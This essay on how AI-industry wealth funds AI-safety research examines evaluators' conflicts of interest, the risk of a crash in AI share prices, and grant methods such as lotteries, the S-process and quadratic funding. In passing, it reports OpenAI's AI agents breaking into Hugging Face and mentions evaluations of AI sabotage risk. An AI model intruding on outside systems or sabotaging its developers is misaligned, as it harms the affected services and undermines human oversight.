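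Coefficient has adopted a stricter rule for its own investments in companies that do AI-safety or biosecurity work. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient will donate any shares it receives to that foundation, which buys mosquito nets. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial stake in the companies. This is a neat solution because a malaria charity can own AI shares without judging AI companies. But the rule covers only Coefficient's new investments, and the couple made their own investment in Anthropic years earlier.

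### Forty billion dollars a year

In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to "four or five Gates Foundations" (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That sum would still be less than 10% of all American giving.

Berger took the figure from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and assumed that donors would spend 10% of that, or $37 billion, a year. The estimate depends on both listings going ahead, on share prices and on how quickly donors spend. American law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% a year, and at that rate donors would spend $18.5 billion.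 Many donors instead use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which they recommend grants, and the law sets no minimum payout for these.

The $40 billion would also be split among all causes, from malaria to universities. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, more than the $1.78 billion expected from all its main grantmakers in 2026. Berger said that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much the new donors would give through it.

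Coefficient Giving has already begun to rely less on Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, over twice the previous year's amount. If Anthropic employees supply much of the next increase, Coefficient will have many more donors but may depend more heavily on one company's share price.

### How the conflict arises

Companies ask non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research to assess their AI systems. In July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger said that organisations like it "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

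The conflict of interest develops in several steps:

1. An evaluator needs access to models, sometimes before their release, and only the company can give it.
2. An evaluator that charges the company for its verdict has an obvious reason to please it, so some evaluators live on donations instead.
3. Many of the people most willing to donate work for AI companies or invested in them early, and their wealth rises with the companies' value.
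4. An alarming report could lower that value, so a donor can lose money when an evaluator does its job well.
5. The evaluator may keep this in mind when deciding what to test and how to describe the results.

If a damaging report took 2% off Anthropic's value, its shareholders would lose $30 billion, about 17 times what the field's main grantmakers expected to give to AI safety in 2026. A donor with $1 billion in shares would lose $20 million.

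A donor who has promised to give away 80% of those shares would personally lose only $4 million, and charity would lose the other $16 million. The promise reduces the donor's selfish motive to protect the share price but leaves an altruistic one, because someone who plans to spend the money on preventing extinction could sincerely believe that a lower price would lead to more deaths.

A selection effect is possible here too, since Anthropic's employees may simply prefer evaluators whose methods seem sensible to them. Transformer expects Anthropic money to benefit groups that run safety tests or develop practical rules for companies, and little of it to reach groups that want to stop AI development.

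### Who may pay an evaluator

METR has tightened its rules on donations as this money has grown. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, once wrote that it would accept gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, provided these gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR had told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was usually stricter in practice. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company.

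That is a strict rule, but AI wealth can still reach METR indirectly. METR lists pooled funds among its supporters, including Longview Philanthropy's. If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund and its managers choose METR, the employee has neither made nor directed the donation to METR. METR also receives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from that fund's 2025 round, with Jaan Tallinn as the source. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

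METR's other named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures is on the list, though METR says it has many other supporters. This weakens Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, which relied on a link through Moskovitz's foundation.

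Refusing AI money makes it harder for an evaluator to hire. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, particularly as AI companies were raising their salaries quickly. An evaluator that turns down the fastest-growing source of donations has to compete for staff with companies whose shares are making their employees rich.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. In March 2026, Transformer found no published policies on gifts from AI companies' employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI, three other non-profits that work on AI risk. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that AI evaluators should model themselves on larger, established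 industries. Those industries have conflicts of interest too. Companies usually pay their own auditors, and before 2008 credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they overrated.

Smith's interview with Berger doesn't mention whether OpenAI paid Redwood for its work on the Hugging Face breach. Even if Redwood worked unpaid, it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the evidence.

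Access may give companies more influence than money does, because a donor who dislikes a report can only withhold future gifts, while a company that provides access may be able to keep evidence out of the report. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free computing credit from them, and Barnes listed free model access among its conflicting incentives. Early on, METR tested models under confidentiality agreements and had no right to publish what it found, so it asked people not to call those tests audits. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. But according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve what non-public evidence appeared in the public version.

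### Colleagues, spouses and former employers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the work on the February 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. The policy recommends outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims by people with no financial interest in the company concerned. Karnofsky himself pointed out that this is difficult because many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI-safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the organisations best placed to do the reviews.

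Whether such an organisation has a financial interest depends on what counts as one. A charity that has sold its donated Anthropic shares owns no part of the company, but it may still be hoping for another gift next year.

People also move between the funders, the companies and the evaluators. Joe Carlsmith, who led Open Philanthropy's research on how dangerous AI might be, left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast at Open Philanthropy, is now at METR. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on using AI against disease. According to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna chairs Coefficient, so the head of the field's largest funder is also an early investor in Anthropic.

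A good explanation for these moves is that very few people knew much about AI risk ten years ago, so organisations that need this expertise keep hiring the same people.

Disclosure of these ties has been uneven. When Open Philanthropy described its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Later that year it stopped publishing such details. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, said that both organisations' communications teams had seen his post before he published it, but that he was speaking only for himself. If METR can't remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose the conflict in any assessment affected. Transformer, which published one of the fullest accounts of these ties, disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder.

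Disclosure also leaves the conflict of interest in place. One reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares, arguing that someone in his position shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that a model was unsafe. But if companies paid safety staff much less than other employees, good researchers who also cared about money would have more reason to work on making models more powerful.

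### Is the conflict as bad as it looks?

Defenders of this funding can say that a company no longer controls shares its employees have donated. This is true of an outright gift to an independent charity. For example, an Anthropic executive who objected to a report could not take back money an employee had already given to its authors.

It is much less true of the largest sums. Anthropic wholly owns the company that will hold its Public Benefit Fund's shares, and says it chose this arrangement over a conventional charity for flexibility. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. Anthropic's founders still run Anthropic and will choose when and where to give. All three could fund critics, and perhaps will, but the criticism would be of a company the funder runs or controls.

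Evaluators have also published findings unfavourable to AI companies. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025, mostly running on Anthropic's models, took 19% longer to finish their tasks but believed they had worked faster. METR also reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that one of its models would commit sabotage. It praised the company for seeking an outside opinion, but said that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its own methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review.

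Both findings are examples of independence, and METR published the first while companies were selling such tools by promising speed. But neither finding stopped a company from releasing a product. A report that delayed a valuable model just before a listing or a large sale of shares would be a better test, and an evaluator that depended on shareholders might pass it too. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, doubts that anyone should rely on that happening. He told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that AI companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability mechanisms.

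Governments could pay instead, and METR already gets some money from British and European bodies. But Berger says that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropy can act before governments are ready to regulate. If he is right, refusing all AI-derived money would make outside scrutiny more independent but would also reduce the amount of it for now.

### The case for holding AI shares

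A donor who wants to reduce the danger from AI has one good reason to keep AI shares, a strategy investors call mission hedging. The shares should be worth most when AI is advancing fastest, which is probably also when safety work is most needed.

Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or stall. A fund with $100 million in government bonds has $100 million either way. A fund that holds AI shares has $180 million if AI advances quickly and $20 million if it stalls, an average of $100 million. Suppose also that each $1 million of safety work does one unit of good if AI stalls but four if it advances quickly. The bond fund then buys 250 units of good on average, and the share fund buys 370.

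The argument fails if share prices fall while AI keeps advancing. Cheap rival models, for example, could destroy Anthropic's profits without making AI any safer. If safety work were equally urgent in both cases, each fund would buy 400 units on average, and the shares would only add risk. Anthropic's share price depends on how the company fares against its competitors as well as on the progress of AI. A fund with shares in many AI companies would therefore be a better hedge than one with only Anthropic's.

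The field may also be unable to use a windfall well. A Coefficient grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI-safety grants. If they have far more money than they can carefully allocate, the last $80 million will do much less good than the first $20 million, which makes swings in the value of a share-based fund more harmful.

Mission hedging makes more sense for a foundation than for the institutes it supports, because a foundation can save in good years and spend in bad ones, while an institute must pay salaries every month.

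### If the shares fall

Suppose an institute gets 60% of its budget from donors whose money is in AI shares. If the shares fall by 80% and those donors cut their giving in proportion, the institute loses 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of its budget. If it had 40 staff and a budget of $10 million a year, it would be left with $5.2 million, enough for about 21 staff.

| Share of budget that depends on AI shares | Shares fall 30% | Shares fall 50% | Shares fall 80% |
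|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% loss | 10% loss | 16% loss |
| 60% | 18% loss | 30% loss | 48% loss |
| 90% | 27% loss | 45% loss | 72% loss |

A fall of 80% is severe but has close precedents. Shares in Facebook's parent company, the original source of Moskovitz's wealth, lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants soon afterwards.

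In autumn 2026 grantmakers were openly asking how a crash in AI would affect the field. Chen had raised the possibility, and TNW wrote that independent scrutiny was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Both worried that several donors could run short of money at once for the same reason.

Having three equal donors gives an institute less protection if their wealth is in the same shares. If each has a 10% chance of pulling out in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three leave together is 0.1%. If all three own the same shares and would pull out only in a crash, the chance is 10%, the same as with one donor.

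This makes the field's apparent progress towards having more funders look less reassuring. AI safety's effective number of funders is about 2.6 on the estimates for 2026. But a crash might hit Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation together. If they are counted as one funder, they provide 90% of the money and the effective number falls to about 1.2. That is close to a worst case, since Moskovitz also made money from Facebook and Longview has donors outside AI.

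A crash would probably do less damage than the collapse of FTX in one respect. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a pathogen-detection project at the non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations from shares that employees had legitimately earned. An institute that had already moved its donations out of AI shares could keep the money. A crash would also make researchers easier to hire, because AI companies would have less to offer them.

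Some dangers from AI would remain after the money had gone. Existing models would still be in use, companies short of cash might cut their safety teams first, and governments might conclude that AI was no longer a problem. Evaluators would be most useful to the public then if they had enough donors outside the industry to keep working. METR refuses gifts from AI companies' employees, which limits its growth while shares are rising but leaves it with less funding to lose when they fall.

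## Lotteries, voting, regranting and other ways to choose grants

An institute that fears a fall in AI shares can look for donors whose wealth comes from other sources. Another approach is to keep the same donors but change how they choose grants. A donor can let chance pick among good proposals, give budgets to independent evaluators, match the gifts of many small donors, or ask ordinary citizens to decide. Each method takes some decisions away from the donor, but often not the most important ones.

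### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and chance decides among the rest. Funders differ in how much they leave to chance:

| Funder | Grants | What reviewers decide | What chance decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Research Council of New Zealand | Explorer Grants, NZ$150,000 | Whether an idea is workable and could be transformative | All the winners among those that pass |
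| Swiss National Science Foundation | Many kinds | Which proposals are clearly good enough or clearly not | Close calls at the funding line |
| Volkswagen Foundation | Experiment!, up to €120,000 | The jury's favourites, and which others are good enough | Extra winners from the others |
| British Academy | Small Research Grants, up to £10,000 | Whether a proposal meets a quality threshold | All the winners among those that pass |

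New Zealand's council was the first major government funder to try awarding grants by lottery. When Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed its applicants, 63% of the 126 who replied accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant. Supporters often argue that lotteries save time, but most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application.

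The Swiss foundation uses a statistical model to estimate each proposal's rank and how uncertain that rank is. It draws lots only among proposals whose plausible ranks fall on both sides of the funding line. Suppose it has 100 proposals and money for 30. If 24 are clearly above the line and 15 are too close to it to rank with confidence, the foundation funds the 24 and draws lots among the 15 for the last six grants. The Volkswagen Foundation's lottery, which ran from 2017 to 2020, instead gave a second chance to risky ideas that the jury had found acceptable but had not picked.

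Applications to the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 after its lottery began in 2022, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). About 60% pass the threshold for entering the draw. An Academy official quoted in SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* puts the overall success rate at 27%, so a proposal that reaches the draw has roughly a 45% chance (27/60) of being funded.

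Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13% of applicants and 11% of winners before the lottery, and 19% and 17% afterwards. Most of the gain in awards came from more of them applying rather than from the draw itself, since their share of awards was about 85% of their share of applications before the change and 89% after it. The official thought the lottery had attracted people who "perhaps self-disqualified themselves in the past". That would matter in existential-risk research, where some critics may never apply because they expect a refusal. But the Academy had no comparison group, and publicity about the scheme could also have brought in applicants.

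The effect on institutions was much smaller. The share of awards going to independent researchers or to people outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87%. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that rejected applicants also found the outcome easier to accept.

The time savings are less certain. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the example of 300 people who each spend a day applying for a one-year fellowship, which adds up to more research time than the fellowship pays for. Applications to the British Academy rose from 600 to 1,100, so each applicant would have to spend 45% less time for the total to stay the same. Applicants don't get a quick answer either, because reviewers still have to read every application. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025)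 set a deadline of 5 November, with results due by 15 April.

The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and it can't yet tell how the research turned out. Until then, the evidence on quality comes mostly from theory. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) presents a computer model in which a laboratory that publishes more passes its methods on to more newcomers. Careless methods produce papers faster, so standards in the model fall even if nobody cheats.

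One modelling study compared funders who reward publications, reward rigour, choose at random, or hold a lottery after excluding laboratories with too many false positives. The lottery that excluded those laboratories reduced false discoveries, especially when journals also published negative results and peer review improved. To see why false positives matter, suppose a tenth of the ideas that scientists test are true, and they detect 80% of those. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the false ideas, 36% of their positive results are wrong. If they wrongly confirm 30%, the share rises to 77%.

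The threshold probably accounts for much of that effect, since pure chance does not favour careful laboratories. Holman and Bruner's critics had already found, in a different model, that random funding could offset a biased sponsor. But the reviewers in Smaldino and colleagues' lottery know each laboratory's false-positive rate, and nobody can calculate one for estimates of human extinction. Reviewers would have to judge the arguments instead, and their sympathies could affect the result.

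Suppose 60 applicants share a donor's outlook and 40 don't. If the donor's staff pass 60% of the proposals they sympathise with and 30% of the rest, 36 sympathetic proposals and 12 dissenting ones enter the lottery. Dissenters can then expect 25% of the grants, although they made 40% of the applications. Having outsiders set the threshold would help. The lottery still protects a critic who passes the threshold, because the donor can no longer refuse the grant out of annoyance.

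### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process relies on more human judgement than a lottery does. Evaluators, called recommenders, state how valuable further money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. An algorithm then uses those values to distribute money for the recommenders, taking turns between them (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have $100,000 and take turns giving $1,000 to one of two groups. The table shows how much value each evaluator sees in another $1,000.

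| Money the group already has | Ana: AI group | Ana: nuclear group | Ben: AI group | Ben: nuclear group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $50,000 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| $100,000 to $150,000 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

1. Ana and Ben both give to the AI group until it has $50,000, half from each of them.
2. Ben now sees a value of 6 in giving more to the AI group and 7 in giving to the nuclear group, so he switches. Ana stays with the AI group.
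3. By the time Ben has given the nuclear group $50,000, Ana has brought the AI group to $100,000. Ben sees a value of 5 in the nuclear group and only 3 in the AI group, so he continues.
4. When the money runs out, the AI group has $125,000 and the nuclear group has $75,000.

If the computer had averaged their values and spent the $200,000 in order of the averages, the nuclear group would have got only $50,000. Taking turns therefore helps a project that one evaluator values highly and another doesn't.

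It also gives people a reason to lie. If Ben claimed that the AI group was worthless, Ana would still give it $100,000, and he could spend his whole budget on the nuclear group. By his own values, that outcome is worth 1,350 points, compared with 1,300 if he is honest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. He thinks the fund has been unusually good at getting people not to try.

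The donor keeps a good deal of control. Jaan Tallinn tells the software how much he values deferring to each recommender, and in 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts. If a donor moved $20,000 from Ben's budget to Ana's, and the two split shared grants in proportion to their budgets, the nuclear group would receive $60,000 instead of $75,000, even though neither evaluator had changed their mind.

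The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results suggest that this control matters. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations from twelve people. Six evaluated applications in the main track, three in a "Freedom" track and three in a "Fairness" track. The fund also added an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's values. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The Fairness recommenders directed only $1.8 million.

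Some of that difference may come from how much more money each group thought its applicants could use. But Tallinn decided how much to defer to each person, so his preferences probably explain much of it.

The process did let small groups of evaluators make large bets. The Freedom recommenders accounted for 97% of the $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and nearly 99% of the $1 million for PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour. A majority vote of all twelve evaluators might have rejected both.

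About 86% of the money went to AI, 7.5% to biosecurity and less than 1% to other global catastrophic risks. People who disagree about which AI groups deserve money can still agree that most of it should go to AI. In 2026 the fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* puts these rounds at $6 million to $12 million, or about 30% of the year's planned total. That change came from how the organisers divided the budget, not from the evaluators' scores.

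### Evaluators and their paymasters

A 2026 recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the work took far longer than the promised 30 hours. The recommender had to look at up to 200 applications and assess at least 50, which leaves about 35 minutes for each assessment even if skimming everything takes only an hour. Applicants waited five months for a decision. One experienced evaluator had entered values implying that no applicant could usefully spend more than $1.7 million, then raised some of them after a colleague objected. (Someone who thought they might be that evaluator replied that the original figures made more sense in context.)

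The fund's software team replied that recommenders did divide up the detailed work, and that other grantmakers had approved more than $8 million in fast grants that April and May. Another recommender endorsed the criticism but said the fund had suggested they wait to write about their main concern until it settled a policy. This shows that evaluators can also feel pressure over what they publish, though it need not have been censorship, since the policy was unfinished.

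Even the critic thought the S-process kept the giving "responsive to the funders' views" and avoided handing a foundation too much power. Many donors would consider that its main attraction, but someone who wants researchers to depend less on donors' views would see it as a weakness.

Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, also has doubts about how the fund uses it. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he calls the fund "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows. His *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a rival platform he launched that year with the same basic method. Funders there can follow any evaluator, bring in their own or choose projects themselves. They split shared grants in proportion to their budgets and cannot block one another's grants.

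Habryka's tentative list for the first round came to about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, $5 million from Moskovitz and at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. On those figures the effective number of funders is about four, compared with 1.8 for AI safety as a whole in 2025. But the platform is less secure than that suggests, because Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders giving another $10 million, and without Moskovitz the other funders on the list added up to only about $9.3 million.

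Lightcone Commons also gives evaluators a financial reason to please donors. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so one trusted with $5 million earns $100,000. Habryka chooses the evaluators whom funders don't bring in themselves. Many of the first evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, were already prominent in AI-risk circles. Evaluators don't have to discuss their choices with each other, though Habryka expects funders to trust them less if they don't. Lightcone Commons had decided its first round by November 2026, too recently to judge what the grants achieved.

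### Regranting and donor lotteries

In regranting, a funder gives independent people budgets and lets them make grants on their own judgement. The FTX Future Fund tried this on a large scale and valued its regrantors for finding people and projects that its own staff would probably have missed.

Manifund, an online platform founded in 2023, lets the public see who chose a project and why. In 2025 it made 234 AI-safety grants worth about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. Coefficient made 226, worth $400 million, an average of about $1.8 million. A small, odd project is therefore much more likely to fit Manifund's scale.

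Less is known about what Manifund's grants achieved. In 2023, some of its regrantors gave early money to the founders of Timaeus, which studies how AI models change during training. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for Timaeus. Later funding shows that other grantmakers liked the project, but they may share the regrantors' tastes. A better evaluation would follow all of a regrantor's grants and the projects they turned down, but nobody appears to have published one for Manifund.

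The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers some evidence on how early funding decisions compare with later ones. Before its main round, individual grantmakers can give fast "speculation grants". In 2025 the main round's recommendations covered $6.15 million of these early grants and fell short of them by another $0.59 million, so the later evaluators supported about 91% of the early money. They could see what their colleagues had funded, so their judgments weren't independent, and the figure seems to leave out groups that received an early grant but no final recommendation.

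The early grantmakers also have much control over which applicants are considered. More than 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. The S-process may let one enthusiastic evaluator get an unusual project funded, but the project normally needs support from an early grantmaker before it is evaluated.

In a donor lottery, small donors pool their money and one of them, chosen at random, decides where all of it goes. Each person's chance of winning is their gift divided by the total. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 5% chance of directing $100,000, so on average they direct the same $5,000 they put in.

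A donor lottery saves time because only the winner has to do much research. If twenty donors each spent 40 hours choosing a charity, they would use 800 hours between them. A lottery winner could spend 100 hours investigating one large grant and still save the group 700. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student who won a $100,000 lottery held in 2017, could choose grants without needing a foundation's staff to agree. He gave the largest share of the money to ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

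The lottery winner is also independent of the big donors, but the pot is usually much smaller than their budgets. A lottery would need 8,000 people to put in $5,000 each to direct a tenth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. A lottery among twenty donors replaces twenty judgements with one, so several modest donations to neglected subjects can become a single donation to a popular one.

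### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding uses the number of donors, as well as the size of their gifts, to decide how to share a matching fund. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018. If people give a project amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, its total funding is:

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the project gets the square of that sum, $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100. Both projects raised $100 from donors, but the fund adds $9,900 to the first and nothing to the second.

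Multiplying out the square gives the original gifts plus a subsidy of 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) for every pair of different donors. A hundred people who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, so the subsidy is $9,900. The formula treats wide support as evidence that a project benefits many people who would each prefer somebody else to pay. Matching funds are limited, so organisers usually reduce every project's subsidy by the same proportion.

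The same arithmetic makes cheating profitable. One person who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts can get a project $10,000 instead of $100. Real people can do something similar by agreeing to support each other's projects. If 100 friends each run a project and give $1 to every project in the group, each spends $100 and their own project receives $10,000 (before any reduction for a limited fund).

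Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding for open-source software since 2019, has faced both problems. It introduced a system that scores evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person, and it reduced the match for groups of accounts that gave to the same projects. This reduction can affect honest members of a community who like the same things as well as fraudsters. Some users apparently gave to projects hoping that the makers would later reward supporters with valuable tokens, which made a gift a less reliable sign that the donor valued the work.

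Another difficulty is that few people know existential-risk research well enough to compare projects. If only researchers could vote, most voters might depend on the same donor, but if anyone could vote, a popular campaign would have an advantage over a technical paper. Whoever supplies the matching fund also still decides its size and, normally, which subjects qualify.

### Citizens as grantmakers

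Participatory grantmaking gives decisions to people outside the funder, often those the grants are meant to help. Since 2014, for example, Paris has let residents vote on which local projects to fund, using roughly 5% of the city's investment budget in the early years. A citizens' assembly instead selects members at random so that the group resembles the population, then gives them time and expert advice.

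The Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn gave €25 million to such a group in 2024. Its 50 members met over six weekends and divided the money among 77 organisations, an average of about €325,000 each. The rules excluded some recipients, such as groups that were unconstitutional or run for profit, but the assembly chose which subjects to support, and Engelhorn had no veto. She therefore had almost no influence over the grants, though she could still decide whether to give the assembly more money afterwards.

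Other schemes give outsiders a smaller role. Humanity AI, an initiative backed by ten philanthropies, offers $10 million through its *Open Call for Proposals* for American projects in which communities are "setting the agenda, not just informing it". The call is limited to education, work and the arts. Applicants can define their own goals within those limits, but funding community-led work does not itself let communities choose the grants.

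Opponents of giving more people control over grants fear that it would end bets on neglected ideas. A random group of citizens might well prefer hospitals or conservation to research on AI, and a cause that most people already support is unlikely to be neglected. Some critics of Cremer and Kemp therefore thought that democratic grantmaking would make hits-based giving impossible.

Their argument is strongest against majority votes. Suppose five members of a 50-person assembly want to fund research on engineered pandemics. A majority vote could leave that research with nothing, but if each member controlled an equal share of €25 million, the five could give it €2.5 million. They would still need to know enough to find good researchers, or have someone they trusted to do it.

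Others reply that if the case for existential-risk research is strong, its advocates should be able to persuade an informed random group. If they fail, the fault could lie with the arguments, the advocates or the listeners, and it would be useful to know which. Nobody seems to have tested this with a large existential-risk budget. Critics also worry that it would be undemocratic to limit the assembly to extinction in advance. But every assembly needs a question, and this one could still disagree with Coefficient about how much to spend on nuclear war, AI or climate change.

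### Budget, topics and winners

| Method | Who sets the budget | Who sets the eligible topics | Who picks the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial lottery | The funder | The funder | Chance, after reviewers remove weak proposals |
| S-process | The donors | Donors and organisers | Evaluators, with weights set by the donors |
| Regranting | The donors | The donors or the platform | Individual regrantors |
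| Donor lottery | The small donors | Usually the winner | One donor chosen by chance |
| Quadratic funding | Small donors and whoever supplies the match | The organisers | Small donors, through their gifts |
| Engelhorn's assembly | The donor, once | The assembly, within a few exclusions | The assembly |

A funder can adopt a new way of picking grantees without changing how it chooses topics. Bak-Coleman describes a programme at the Laude Institute, founded by the technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, with $17.25 million in public money as well as money from the technology industry. A committee gives eight teams $250,000 each, and after six months they compete for a $10 million grant. Bak-Coleman objects that the eligible topics, which include retraining workers, favour research the industry already wants.

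Dividing a donor's budget among more people also doesn't add a new source of money. Suppose Coefficient had let ten independent groups each allocate $10 million of its 2025 AI-safety budget. The field's effective number of funders would have risen from about 1.8 to 3.2 if measured by who chose the grants, but stayed at about 1.8 if measured by who provided the money.

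## Rules that limit a donor's hold on a research institute

An institute can decide how much of a donor's money to take, how long to make it last and what to put in the contract, though it can't make the donor hold a lottery. Most of these protections cost money or slow the work down, and none guards against everything.

### Caps and matching

An institute with a funding cap limits the share of its budget that it takes from any one donor, so it loses at most that share if the donor leaves or takes offence. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that many of its leading grantees wanted to get only a minority of their money from a single source such as Good Ventures.

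If an institute caps its main donor's share of total funding at 50% and raises $1 million from other donors, it can accept at most $1 million from the main donor. Each additional dollar from other donors lets it accept another dollar from the main donor. In general, if the cap is a fraction *c* and other donors give *O*, the main donor can give at most *O* × *c* / (1 − *c*).

| Cap on the main donor | Most it can give per outside dollar | Outside money needed for a $4M budget |
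|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.25 | $3.2M |
| 50% | $1 | $2M |
| 75% | $3 | $1M |

Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit "match", and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors. It also tells prospective AI-safety donors that it can usually show them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. This claim is meant to attract donors, but a 50% cap alone could account for the twofold figure, because $1 from a new donor lets the institute spend $2.

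In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, partly to make grantees more independent. Jaan Tallinn pays these pledges only if other donors give too. They made up $9.7 million of the fund's $34.3 million in recommendations, or 28%. Nearly all of the $1 million for PIBBSS was in matching pledges, as was $1.4 million of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The fund's algorithm also favoured applicants who accepted a match, because it counted the outside money they would have to raise. Matching helps groups that are good at fundraising, but a critic with few other supporters might do better with a smaller, unconditional grant.

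Caps also magnify the loss of outside funding. If an outside donor withdraws $300,000 from an institute that has reached its 50% cap, the institute has to turn down $300,000 from its main donor too.

If every AI-safety group had adopted a 50% cap in 2025, the field's total funding would have fallen by 44%, even if funders other than Coefficient had spread their money perfectly across groups. Those funders gave $154 million, so Coefficient could have given only $154 million instead of $400 million. On the forecasts for 2026, the same calculation gives a fall of only 12%, because other funders expect to give much more. Caps therefore reduce funding least when a field already has several large donors, although such a field also has the least need for them.

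GiveWell has a stricter cap, limiting support from Coefficient and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). The cap protects its researchers' salaries but doesn't cover money that GiveWell directs to other charities. In 2026 Coefficient committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. By comparison, GiveWell committed a total of $418 million in grants in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). If Coefficient left, GiveWell could still pay its staff, but they would have far less money to direct.

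### Long grants, reserves and endowments

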